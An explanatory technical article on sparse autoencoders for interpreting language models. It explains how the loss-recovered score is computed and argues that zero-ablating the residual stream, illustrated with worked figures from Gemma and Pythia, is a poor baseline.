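# Loss recovered and zero ablation as measures of sparse autoencoder fidelity

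## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how is it tested inside a language model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers use SAEs to interpret language models, hoping that each direction will represent something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script or a run of DNA bases. Because the approximation is inexact, anyone who uses an SAE to explain a model needs to know how much of the model's behaviour the approximation preserves, which is called its fidelity. Researchers usually test this by replacing the original activations with the SAE's approximation as the model runs and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Many papers report the result as a percentage called loss recovered, which compares this decline with the one caused by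 setting the same activations to zero.

### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token (its embedding), passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, and converts the final vector at each position into next-token probabilities. Each block contains an attention layer, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

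Neither layer overwrites the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds it on. With h_l for the vectors after block l, *MoRFI* (2026) gives the update in two steps:

b_l = h_(l−1) + Attention(Norm(h_(l−1)))

h_l = b_l + MLP(Norm(b_l))

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before the layer uses it. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing, and a layer can affect a later one only by adding something to the stream that the later layer uses.

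The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results. Models seem to handle this through superposition, in which each of many features has its own direction and the directions overlap. This works tolerably well as long as only a few features are present at once, but it means the features can't be read off one coordinate at a time. The coordinates are also arbitrary, since rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

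### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE is an attempt to find those overlapping directions from the activations alone. It has two halves. For an activation vector x with n dimensions, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write them as:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. What remains is f(x), a list of M non-negative numbers, with M much larger than n. Each entry is the activation of one latent, and each latent owns one column of W_dec, its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies every active latent's direction by that latent's activation, sums the results and adds a bias. If latents 17, 902 and 11,000 fire on some token with strengths 4, 2.5 and 1, the reconstruction x̂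 is 4 times direction 17, plus 2.5 times direction 902, plus direction 11,000, plus b_dec. (Older papers say "feature" both for the SAE's unit and for whatever the model itself may represent. Keeping "latent" for the SAE's unit leaves open whether the two match.)

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a latent of the kind researchers hope to find, one that fires mostly on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens for the paper's small one-layer model, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. No single neuron in the model responded to Arabic script this selectively.

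Sparsity is what makes the exercise worth anything. With many more latents than dimensions and nothing to hold them back, an SAE could copy its input perfectly using arbitrary directions. Training therefore has to balance two aims. One is a small squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², the sum over all n coordinates of the squared difference between the original and the copy. The other is a small number of active latents. The average number active per token is called L0, and researchers have several ways of keeping it down:

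- Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, add a penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). It is easy to optimise, but it also drags every active latent towards zero.
- Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each token, a design called TopK that sets L0 directly.
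- Lieberum and colleagues give each latent a learned threshold, zero everything below it (JumpReLU), and penalise the count of active latents itself.

The resulting dictionaries are wide and very sparse. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of the Gemma 3 models, with between about 16,000 and a million latents and target L0 values from 10 to 150. Even the densest of these SAEs uses only around 1% of its latents on a typical token. For a given SAE design, tightening the sparsity constraint lowers L0 but raises the reconstruction error. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without its L0, which is why papers plot fidelity against L0 as a curve.

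### Loss in nats

Squared error measures the distance between activation vectors. To find out how an imperfect copy affects the model's predictions, researchers usually measure cross-entropy (CE) loss, which is the average of −ln p over many positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Suppose the next token after "the kettle began to" is "boil". If a model gives "boil" a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. Loss is measured in nats, named after the natural logarithm, and each extra nat means the model gave the correct token about 2.7 times less probability.

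A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens gives each token a probability of 1/V, so its loss is ln V nats on any text. That is about 0.69 nats for two tokens and about 10.8 for 50,000. A model can have a higher loss than this if it puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens. For example, if it gives the correct token a probability of one in a million, its loss on that token is 13.8 nats.

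Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the CE loss. A perplexity of 25 means the model does as well, on average, as one that has narrowed the next token to 25 equally likely candidates.

### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

To test an SAE, researchers take text that it did not train on and run the model as usual up to layer l, where the SAE belongs. At every token position, they pass the activation vector x through the encoder and decoder to get x̂, then replace x with x̂. They run the remaining layers on the substituted vectors, with the weights unchanged, and record the CE loss of the model's predictions. Because later attention layers draw on earlier positions, a bad reconstruction can worsen predictions many tokens later as well as the one at its own position.

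This test gives two CE losses on the same text, L_clean for the unmodified model and L_SAE for the model with the SAE spliced in. L_SAE minus L_clean is the loss increase, also called delta loss. Delisle and Tan (2026) call it the splice cost in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. For the Gemma 2 SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues averaged the loss increase over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about two million positions, excluding special tokens such as the start-of-sequence marker.

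In an early test, Cunningham and colleagues spliced an SAE into layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. Perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which means the loss rose by about 0.47 nats, from 3.22 (L_clean) to 3.69 (L_SAE). They took this to confirm that the SAE had failed to capture all the information in the layer's residual stream.

### Why squared error does not settle the matter

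Reconstruction error is easier to report because it is already computed during training, but it weights every direction in activation space equally, while the downstream layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small error, the change in loss is roughly the error multiplied by the loss's sensitivity in that direction. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of error raises the loss by 5 nats along one direction and by 0.01 nats along another. An SAE error of 0.1 along the first adds 0.5 nats, and an error of 2 along the second adds 0.02 nats. The second error is 400 times larger when squared (4 against 0.01), but it adds only 1/25 as much to the loss.

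In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs that direction accurately removes most of the possible squared error, however poorly it reconstructs the rest.

SAEs with the same squared error can damage a model's predictions by different amounts. Gao and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs on GPT-2 small, all with L0 at 128, and found that TopK SAEs did less damage than the others at the same squared error. Within one design, when L0 was fixed and only the number of latents changed, squared error and loss increase moved together along a clean curve. Squared error therefore seems a decent guide to damage among SAEs of the same design, but a poor one between designs. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) treats reconstruction error as a proxy for how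 well an SAE explains the model's behaviour, so it also reports the loss increase.

A standard SAE trains only on activations and gets no signal from the model's predictions, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, the downstream effects of splicing it in can also serve as a check on what it has learned. This check is less independent for SAEs that do get such a signal in training. McDougall and colleagues, for example, finetuned a few of their SAEs both to reduce squared error and to keep the model's predictions close to the original.

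### No way around the residual stream

How much a reconstruction error degrades the model's predictions also depends on where the SAE is inserted. Researchers commonly train SAEs at three sites in a transformer block: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the block.

Replacing the residual stream h_l with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ at every position changes everything later layers have to work from. Each layer after l takes as input h_l plus whatever the layers in between have added, and those layers also had only h_l to work from. Even the token's identity reaches them through h_l, since the embedding is one of the terms summed in it. Later layers therefore lose whatever the SAE failed to reproduce, and can at best infer some of it from what remains.

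The vector after the block is b_l plus the MLP's output, and splicing in an SAE trained on the MLP output replaces only the second term. The first term, b_l, contains the embedding, the output of every earlier block and the current block's attention output, all of which pass through unchanged. In an invented example, the stream has length 100 and the MLP's output has length 10. A 20% error in reconstructing the MLP output then changes the stream by 2 units, compared with 20 units for a 20% error in reconstructing the stream itself.

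Lieberum and colleagues found that loss increase was consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for MLP and attention SAEs, although all three left roughly the same fraction of variance unexplained. They conjecture that even a large error in a single layer's output has a limited effect because that output is typically a small part of the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found the same gap in Gemma 3. A loss increase of, say, 0.05 nats therefore doesn't indicate the same fidelity at an MLP output as in the residual stream, and comparing SAEs across sites by loss increase alone would favor those that replace less of the model.

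The third loss, L_zero, is measured by replacing every activation vector at the chosen site with a vector of zeros, instead of the SAE's reconstruction, and running the rest of the model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it this way, alongside the clean and reconstructed losses. At an MLP output, this deletes one layer's contribution and leaves b_l unchanged, while in the residual stream it deletes the embedding and everything the model has computed up to that point. L_zero does not depend on the SAE, so for a given model, site and text it is the same for every SAE tested.

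## How is the loss-recovered score computed, and where did it come from?

The loss-recovered score is the position of L_SAE on a scale where L_zero is 0% and L_clean is 100%.

### One formula, written two ways

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the damage the SAE does and subtract it from 1:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_clean) / (L_zero − L_clean)

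The numerator is the loss increase from splicing in the SAE, and the denominator is the loss increase from zero ablation at the same site. The paper writes each loss as CE(φ), the model's average loss with a function φ spliced in at that site. The loss is L_SAE when φ is the SAE, L_clean when φ returns every vector unchanged, and L_zero when φ turns every vector into zeros.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, use a more compact form:

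loss recovered = (L_SAE − L_zero) / (L_clean − L_zero)

The two formulas are equal. Writing the 1 in the first formula as (L_zero − L_clean) / (L_zero − L_clean) and combining the fractions cancels L_clean in the numerator, which leaves (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean). Multiplying the numerator and denominator by −1 gives the SAEBench version.

For a given model, site and text, L_clean and L_zero are constants, so the score is a linear function of L_SAE. It ranks SAEs in the same order as the plain loss increase, and the denominator only sets how many percentage points the score falls for each nat of added loss.

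### Scores of 0, 1 and beyond

Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain the ends of the scale with two extreme cases. An SAE that always outputs the zero vector scores 0%, and one that reproduces its input perfectly scores 100%. Other SAEs could also get these scores. An SAE scores 100% if it leaves the average loss unchanged, which it could do by worsening some predictions and improving others by an equal amount. It scores 0% if its reconstructions raise the average loss as much as zeros would, even if the reconstructions themselves aren't zero.

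The score can also fall outside this range. For example, if L_clean is 3 nats, L_zero is 5, and L_SAE is 6, the score is (5 − 6) / (5 − 3), or −50%, which means the model does worse with the reconstruction than with zeros. This can happen when the SAE outputs large vectors that point in the wrong direction, since these can disrupt the later layers more than zeros do.

If L_SAE is 2.9, the score is 105%. The spliced model then predicts this text slightly better than the original did, perhaps by chance on a small sample, or because the SAE dropped something that was hurting the predictions. This would not make the SAE more faithful than a perfect copy, because it has still changed the model's behaviour.

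The score is meaningful only if zero ablation substantially raises the loss. At a site where zeroing barely changes the loss, the denominator is close to zero, so tiny differences in L_SAE change the score a lot. If zeroing lowers the loss on some text, the denominator is negative, and an SAE that raises the model's loss scores above 100%.

### A worked score for Gemma 2

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs and their latents, lists all three losses for one of the Gemma Scope SAEs on its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. The SAE has 16,384 latents, with about 80 active per token, and reconstructs the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B after block 12, near the middle of the model.

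| Vectors after block 12 | CE loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Original activations (L_clean) | 2.94 |
| SAE reconstruction (L_SAE) | 3.05 |
| Zeros (L_zero) | 12.44 |

The loss increase is 3.05 − 2.94 = 0.11 nats. Zero ablation raises the loss by 12.44 − 2.94 = 9.50 nats, because it deletes everything the later blocks had to work from. The score is therefore

1 − 0.11 / 9.50 = 0.988

The compact form gives the same answer, since 9.39 / 9.50 is also 0.988. Each percentage point at this site is worth 0.095 nats.

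Neuronpedia rounds the score to 0.99. That figure covers any loss increase from about 0.05 to 0.14 nats, so one SAE could raise the loss nearly three times as much as another at this site and get the same rounded score. A reader who also has the three losses can calculate the score more precisely.

### The original use, on a single MLP

Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit the score to Bricken and colleagues, who used it in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Causal scrubbing, a slightly earlier method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour, had already used a loss-recovered ratio with a different baseline.

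Bricken and colleagues wanted to know how much of an MLP layer their latents explained. Their model was a transformer with one block, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and an MLP of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on the outputs of those neurons after the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The SAE they studied most closely had 4,096 latents and recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP provided. Splicing it in therefore raised the model's loss by 21% as much as removing the MLP's activations did. They wrote that more latents or a weaker sparsity penalty could reduce the shortfall, and an extreme case with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

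The denominator, L_zero − L_clean, had a fairly natural meaning in this setting. With the MLP's neurons set to zero, the model could still make predictions from its token embeddings and attention layer, so the denominator measured how much the MLP reduced the loss. The score was the share of that reduction that the SAE preserved. Zero was also an ordinary value for any one neuron, because a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero whenever it is inactive, but that doesn't make it ordinary for all 512 to be inactive at once.

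Even so, Bricken and colleagues warned that the percentage was probably too high. In their advice on choosing SAE settings, they wrote that the model with its MLP ablated "may be an especially bad baseline". The rest of the model learned its weights with the MLP in place, so switching the MLP off does more harm than never having had one. They also mentioned informal experiments, without showing the data, in which a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similarly high percentages. This is thin evidence, but if it holds, a much simpler layer could earn a high score without capturing most of what the original MLP computes.

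"Towards Monosemanticity" gives a separate reason for caution about reading the score as the fraction of the model explained. It predicts a long tail of rare features, with each further percentage point needing more latents than the last. Going from 79% to 94.5% took 32 times as many latents, which fits that prediction, but the larger SAE was chosen as an extreme case and two points can't establish a trend. The paper still treats the 79% as meaningful, because switching individual latents off or on changed the model's predictions in the way their interpretations implied.

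Cunningham and colleagues, publishing in the same year, reported only that perplexity rose from 25 to 40 on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They gave no baseline, and a loss-recovered score can't be computed without L_zero. As a rough illustration, suppose zeroing the stream had raised the loss to 10.8 nats, the loss from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. The score would then have been about 94%, which makes the damage look minor even though the rise in perplexity looks considerable.

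### From one MLP to the residual stream

Rajamanoharan and colleagues applied the score to larger models when they tested a new design, the Gated SAE. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly it activates. The L1 penalty applies only to the first computation, so it no longer shrinks the activation strengths.

They began with the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, which they describe as the closest comparison to Bricken and colleagues' work. They then applied the same formula to five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B, at three sites in each layer: the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream.

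The formula's denominator, L_zero − L_clean, originally measured what one layer contributes. The formula stayed the same when it was applied to the residual stream, but information has no route around that stream, so the denominator there measures the difference in loss between a working model and one whose remaining blocks receive nothing from the text.

Depth also matters because a deep model passes the zeroed stream through many more blocks, which were not trained on such inputs. In the one-layer transformer, only the conversion to next-token probabilities followed the MLP.

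Changing the denominator can change the score a lot. Suppose that zeroing some MLP output raises the loss by 0.5 nats. An SAE at that site that raises the loss by 0.11 nats scores 78%. The SAE after block 12 of Gemma-2-2B also raises the loss by 0.11 nats, but it scores 98.8% because zero ablation raises the loss much more there.

The main finding about Gated SAEs does not depend on this choice of baseline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues plotted loss recovered against L0 for Gated and ordinary SAEs at the same site, giving the ordinary ones 50% more latents to equalise training compute. The Gated SAEs scored higher at matched L0 and needed about half as many active latents to reach comparable fidelity. Both comparisons would come out the same with any other fixed denominator, because changing it only rescales the vertical axis. The baseline matters when someone quotes one of the percentages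 alone or compares percentages from different sites or models.

SAEBench then applied the score almost entirely to the kind of site where its denominator is largest. Karvonen and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, all on the residual stream, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They measure reconstruction by loss recovered, and call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE, since it didn't reliably predict results on their other tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin describes SAEBench as the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs, so the way it measures loss recovered now affects a good deal of other work.

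### Settings that change the result

Whoever runs the test has to choose several settings that the formula doesn't specify. The configuration for one set of SAE evaluation results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has separate fields for the dataset, the context size, the number of batches, the model's numerical precision, and whether to exclude special tokens from reconstruction. SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the documentation for the suite's code, describes a configuration file with recommended defaults for each evaluation. Users can change these defaults, and two scores are comparable only if their settings match.

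How much a setting matters again depends on the denominator. Suppose a change of settings adds 0.05 nats to the loss increase and leaves the other losses unchanged. The score falls by about half a percentage point at the Gemma site, but by 10 points at the MLP site with a 0.5-nat denominator.

An evaluator can replace the activation vector at every position or only at some, and replacing fewer usually does less damage to the model's predictions. The most important position to consider is the start-of-sequence marker, which many models receive as their first token. Its activation vector is often far larger than those of ordinary tokens, and attention heads in later layers often place much of their weight on it. An SAE that was not trained on such vectors may reconstruct this one badly, and attention then spreads the error to every later position. Keeping the original vector at that position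 avoids this problem and lowers L_SAE.

The evaluator must also choose whether to replace the marker's vector when measuring L_zero. If the marker keeps its vector, later layers still receive one real vector, but if every position is zeroed, they receive none. A consistent test would treat the marker the same way in both runs. Leaving the marker out of the loss average is a separate decision, because an evaluator can drop a position from the average and still replace its vector.

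**Context length.** Longer passages tend to lower L_clean because the model has more text to predict from. They can also make the SAE increase the loss more, if it was trained on shorter passages and the activations at later positions differ from those in its training data. Neuronpedia lists a context size of 1,024 tokens for the Gemma SAE, but 128 tokens for several of the other evaluations it reports on the same SAE. The SAE Bench documentation's examples include a set of Pythia-70M SAEs with "ctx128" in its name, which presumably refers to a 128-token context.

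An SAE learns directions that are common in its training text, so it will probably do worse on other kinds of text, such as code if it trained mostly on prose. Neuronpedia lists a version of the Pile as the dataset for the Gemma SAE and 409,600 tokens for the reconstruction test. Sampling error should be small with that many tokens. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 3 nats and the tokens were independent, the standard error of each average loss would be about 0.005 nats. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, which makes the true error larger, but L_clean and L_SAE are measured on the same text, so much of the error cancels in their difference.

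Users of SAE Bench set the number format for each model they add. Many researchers run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that saves memory but keeps only two or three significant digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.016 apart between 2 and 4, and about 0.06 apart between 8 and 16. This spacing is coarse for measuring a loss increase of 0.11 nats.

Neuronpedia doesn't state the number format of its CE losses, but they appear to have been rounded to bfloat16. The average lengths it lists for the SAE's input and output vectors are 149.00 and 138.00, and bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers at that size. The three losses, 2.9375, 3.046875 and 12.4375, are also values that bfloat16 can represent exactly. If they were rounded this way, the true loss increase could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.125 nats, but the score would only vary between 98.7% and 99.0%.

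Rajamanoharan and colleagues average each loss over the whole dataset and then take the ratio. Computing a ratio for each passage and averaging the ratios gives a different result. Suppose one passage has losses of 2 (clean), 3 (SAE) and 12 (zero ablation), and another has 4, 5 and 6. The passages score 90% and 50%, which average to 70%. Averaging the losses first gives 3, 4 and 9, for a score of 83%. If zero ablation barely changes the loss on one passage, that passage can have an enormous positive or negative score that dominates the average of ratios.

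AI Safety Foundation's *Reconstruction score metric*, the documentation for another SAE library, contains both versions. The written formula averages the ratios for individual items, while the code beneath it adds up the losses first and divides once. Both methods give 0.667 in the worked example because each of its three items has the same three losses (2, 3 and 5).

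## What happens to a model when its residual stream is set to zero?

For some models, L_zero can be worked out from the architecture without an experiment. In Gemma 2, for example, a residual stream set to zero stays zero through every remaining block, so the model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Its loss is then ln V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the layers add learned constants, called biases, which turn the zeros into a fixed prediction that ignores the text. The loss from this prediction can be far higher than ln V.

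### Following the zeros through Gemma 2

The argument below is derived from the architecture and is not a published result, but each step is easy to check. Suppose an evaluator sets the residual stream to zero at every position after some block.

1. The next layer first normalises its input. Gemma 2 uses RMSNorm, which *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes as (1 + γ) x / RMS(x), where γ is a learned scale and RMS(x) is the square root of the average squared coordinate. For a zero vector this is 0/0 on paper, but in practice the code adds a tiny constant under the root, so the result is zero.
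2. Each attention head multiplies the normalised vectors by matrices to get queries, keys and values, and all of these are zero. The match between every query and key is therefore zero too, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can see. An even average of zero values is still zero.
3. The MLP is of a gated type called GeGLU. It computes two lists of numbers from its input, passes one list through a curve called GELU, and multiplies the lists entry by entry. GELU(0) is 0, so the product is zero.
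4. Gemma 2 normalises the output of each layer again before adding it to the stream, which leaves zero at zero. The block has added nothing, and the next block receives zeros as well.
5. After the last block, the model normalises once more and multiplies by its embedding matrix to get one score, or logit, per token. Every logit is zero. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's technical report on the models, describes a final cap on the logits, 30 × tanh(logit / 30), and this also maps 0 to 0.

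The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With every logit at zero, each token gets e⁰ / (V × e⁰) = 1/V, so

L_zero = −ln(1/V) = ln V

One nonzero bias in a later layer could break this chain. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* writes Gemma 2's attention using only scalings and matrix products, with no bias terms. The parameter counts in *Gemma 2* rule out biases elsewhere in the model. From the listed dimensions, each of the 26 blocks in Gemma-2-2B should have 14,155,776 attention weights, 63,700,992 MLP weights and 9,216 normalisation scales. Multiplying their sum by 26 and adding 2,304 scales for the final normalisation gives 2,024,517,888. This is exactly the number of non-embedding parameters that *Gemma 2* reports, which leaves none for biases.

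### Does the prediction match the measurements?

*Gemma 2* lists a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens and elsewhere rounds it to 256k. The rounding makes no practical difference, because the natural logarithms of 256,128 and 256,000 are 12.4534 and 12.4529. Neuronpedia's unrounded L_zero for Gemma-2-2B is 12.4375, the bfloat16 value nearest to both. Because bfloat16 is so coarse, the match only shows that the true value lies between about 12.41 and 12.47, but a value is unlikely to fall in that narrow range by chance.

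Gemma-7B, from the previous generation, allows a more precise check. According to *Gemma* (2024), the technical report for that generation, the model also has RMSNorm, GeGLU layers and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues zeroed its residual stream after the last of its 28 blocks and measured a loss of 12.4534, which equals ln 256,128 to four decimal places. But only the final normalisation and the conversion to probabilities follow that block, so this result tests only the last step of the derivation.

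L_zero should be 12.45 wherever the stream is set to zero, but at earlier depths the same researchers measured 16.15 after block 6, 30.36 after block 13 and 19.59 after block 20 (counting blocks from 0). If Gemma-7B has no biases either, something in the stream was probably not zero.

The start-of-sequence marker is a likely cause. Evaluators have a reason to treat it differently, since Lieberum and colleagues left it out of SAE training, and Karvonen and colleagues mask special tokens because some SAEs were not trained on them. Suppose the marker kept its vector while every other position was set to zero. Attention heads at the other positions would spread their weight evenly and pick up a small share of the marker's value vector. RMSNorm would then scale this small vector up to standard size, so the next MLP would receive a full-strength input derived from the marker alone. After further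 blocks, the model could make confident predictions that had nothing to do with the text. After the last block, no attention layer remains to carry information from the marker to other positions, which would explain why the loss there is exactly ln V. This explanation fits all four figures but is a conjecture, which rerunning the test with the marker also set to zero would settle.

### Models with biases

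GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation that subtracts the average coordinate, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale g and adds a learned bias b:

LayerNorm(x) = g × (x − mean(x)) / sd(x) + b

For a zero vector, the first term is zero (again because of the tiny constant in the denominator) and only b remains. Every position therefore passes the same vector b to the next layer. Attention then averages identical value vectors, so its result doesn't depend on how the heads distribute their weight. The MLP also receives the same input at every position, so it gives the same output at each. By the end of the model, every position holds the same vector, which depends on the weights and on where the evaluator inserted the zeros, but not on the text.

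The model thus makes the same prediction everywhere. If q(t) is the probability it gives to token t, and p(t) is the share of the text made up of that token, then

L_zero = −Σ p(t) ln q(t)

If a vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and a text is 90% A, an even guess has an average loss of 0.69 nats. A fixed prediction that matches the frequencies has a loss of 0.33 nats, the lowest possible for a prediction that ignores context. A fixed prediction that puts 99% on B has a loss of 4.15 nats. A zeroed stream doesn't occur in training, so the model isn't trained to make a sensible prediction from one, and the prediction q could be anything.

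Measurements on Pythia-2.8B support this. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so predicting every token with equal probability gives a loss of about 10.8 nats. The table gives L_zero at each site that Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested, with the original model's loss beside the model's name.

| Model and block | Residual stream | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B (L_clean 2.54), block 6 | 16.15 | 2.78 | 2.73 |
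| Gemma-7B, block 13 | 30.36 | 2.59 | 2.56 |
| Gemma-7B, block 20 | 19.59 | 2.69 | 2.57 |
| Gemma-7B, block 27 | 12.45 | 26.11 | 3.08 |
| Pythia-2.8B (L_clean 1.97), block 4 | 13.04 | 2.05 | 2.04 |
| Pythia-2.8B, block 12 | 10.66 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| Pythia-2.8B, block 16 | 11.68 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Pythia-2.8B, block 20 | 10.46 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B, block 28 | 27.87 | 2.01 | 1.98 |

Zeroing Pythia's residual stream after block 20 leaves the model slightly better than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Zeroing it after block 28 gives a loss that corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion for the correct token. The losses don't rise or fall steadily with depth, and they seem unlikely to reflect the amount of information in the stream. They seem to depend mostly on which fixed prediction the remaining blocks produce.

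The same derivation applies to GPT-2, where zeroing the stream also deletes the learned position vectors that the model adds to its token embeddings. Gemma and Pythia instead encode position inside each attention layer by rotating the queries and keys.

### Zeroing one layer's output

The two right-hand columns of the table show the effect of zeroing only the output of an MLP or attention layer. This is a much milder intervention, because the rest of the residual stream passes the layer unchanged. After block 13 of Gemma-7B, zeroing the MLP output raises the loss by 0.045 nats, while zeroing the stream raises it by 27.8 nats, about 600 times as much. In Pythia's block 28, zeroing the attention output raises the loss by only 0.006 nats.

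Zero is a more reasonable reference point at these sites, since the ablated model only skips a layer. An SAE can also do about as badly as skipping the layer. One attention SAE for Pythia's block 16, with only 0.3 active latents per token, scored −3.5%.

The last block of Gemma-7B is an exception. Zeroing its MLP output gives a loss of 26.11, an increase of 23.6 nats. Zeroing the whole stream after the same block also deletes that MLP's output, but raises the loss by only 9.9 nats. Presumably the last MLP makes a large correction to what earlier blocks have written, and without it the model assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. An empty stream gives the model no basis for favoring any token, so it can't cause this kind of error. Because removing more information can raise the loss less, L_zero is an unreliable measure of how much information an ablation has removed.

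Zeroing the attention output in the same block shows a further problem. It raises the loss from 2.54 to 3.08. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained an SAE there whose average number of active latents rounds to 0.0, and splicing it in lowered the loss to 2.43. An SAE with no active latents outputs its decoder bias, which is the same vector for every token and so contains no information about the text. The model could evidently do without the information in this attention output on the evaluation text, and the extra loss from zeroing came from taking away a constant that the later computation relies on. (Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute the lower loss to differences between their dataset and the one Gemma trained on.)

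A milder version of this appears at the MLP output of block 6. An SAE there averaged 0.2 active latents per token, so it output only its bias on at least three-quarters of tokens, yet it still recovered 42% of the loss caused by zeroing. Zero ablation removes both the part of the activation that varies with the text and the part that stays the same, and an SAE gets credit for restoring either.

### Why zero is a poor counterfactual for the residual stream

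The loss-recovered score uses L_zero to represent a model that has lost what the SAE is supposed to preserve. Zeroing the residual stream doesn't represent that failure realistically, partly because the stream's vectors are never zero in normal use. RMSNorm also treats a zero vector differently from even a very small one. If an evaluator shrank every vector in Gemma 2's stream to a hundredth of its length, the next layer would receive almost the same input as before, because RMSNorm would scale the vectors back up. The input disappears only when the length is practically zero.

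*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects similarly that zeros push the network away from the activations it normally produces and so inflate the apparent damage, and it uses the average activation over a batch as its baseline instead. The objection fits Pythia well, where a zeroed stream can lead to a confident and badly wrong prediction. It fits Gemma 2 less well, because the later blocks just pass the zeros along. The paper also warns that zeros can destabilise rotary position embeddings, the rotations that encode position in Gemma and Pythia. This seems doubtful when every position is zero. Rotating a zero vector leaves it at zero, and in Pythia the rotations can't affect the result because every position has the same value vector.

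Zeroing the stream also removes token identity, position information and all earlier computation. A model that kept only the current token could still guess that "York" is likely after "New". SAEs tend to lose some of the information at each position, so an experiment that deletes all of it everywhere is weak evidence of how such partial losses affect the model's predictions.

Zeroing the residual stream removes more than information about the text. Many models also have massive activations, which are very large values in a few dimensions of the stream. Delisle and Tan explain that early MLP layers write these values to create attention sinks, positions that attract a large share of attention regardless of the text. Zeroing the stream in the middle of the model deletes the values after those layers have already run. This loss alone can do a lot of harm, since Delisle and Tan cite earlier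 work in which removing individual weights that generate massive activations severely damaged a model. When they trained SAEs without the dominant direction that massive activations create, they added it back before running the rest of the model to preserve the signal for the attention sinks. Sparing only the first position from zeroing would protect the sinks in some models but probably not all, because the massive activations in Llama-3.1-8B are mainly at that position, while those in Qwen-2.5-7B also dominate at other positions.

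A table of token frequencies, which ignores context, would predict text much better than the zeroed model. The table gives common tokens higher probability than rare ones, so its loss is below ln V unless all tokens are equally common. If frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common token appears 1/n as often as the most common one, the table's loss would be about 8.5 nats for a vocabulary the size of Gemma's and 7.6 nats for one the size of Pythia's. The true figure for English text in Gemma is probably lower, because much of its vocabulary serves other languages. By the Zipf estimate, the zeroed Gemma-2-2B does about 3.9 nats worse than the table. Even the lowest residual-stream loss for Pythia, 10.46 nats, is nearly 3 nats worse than its table's.

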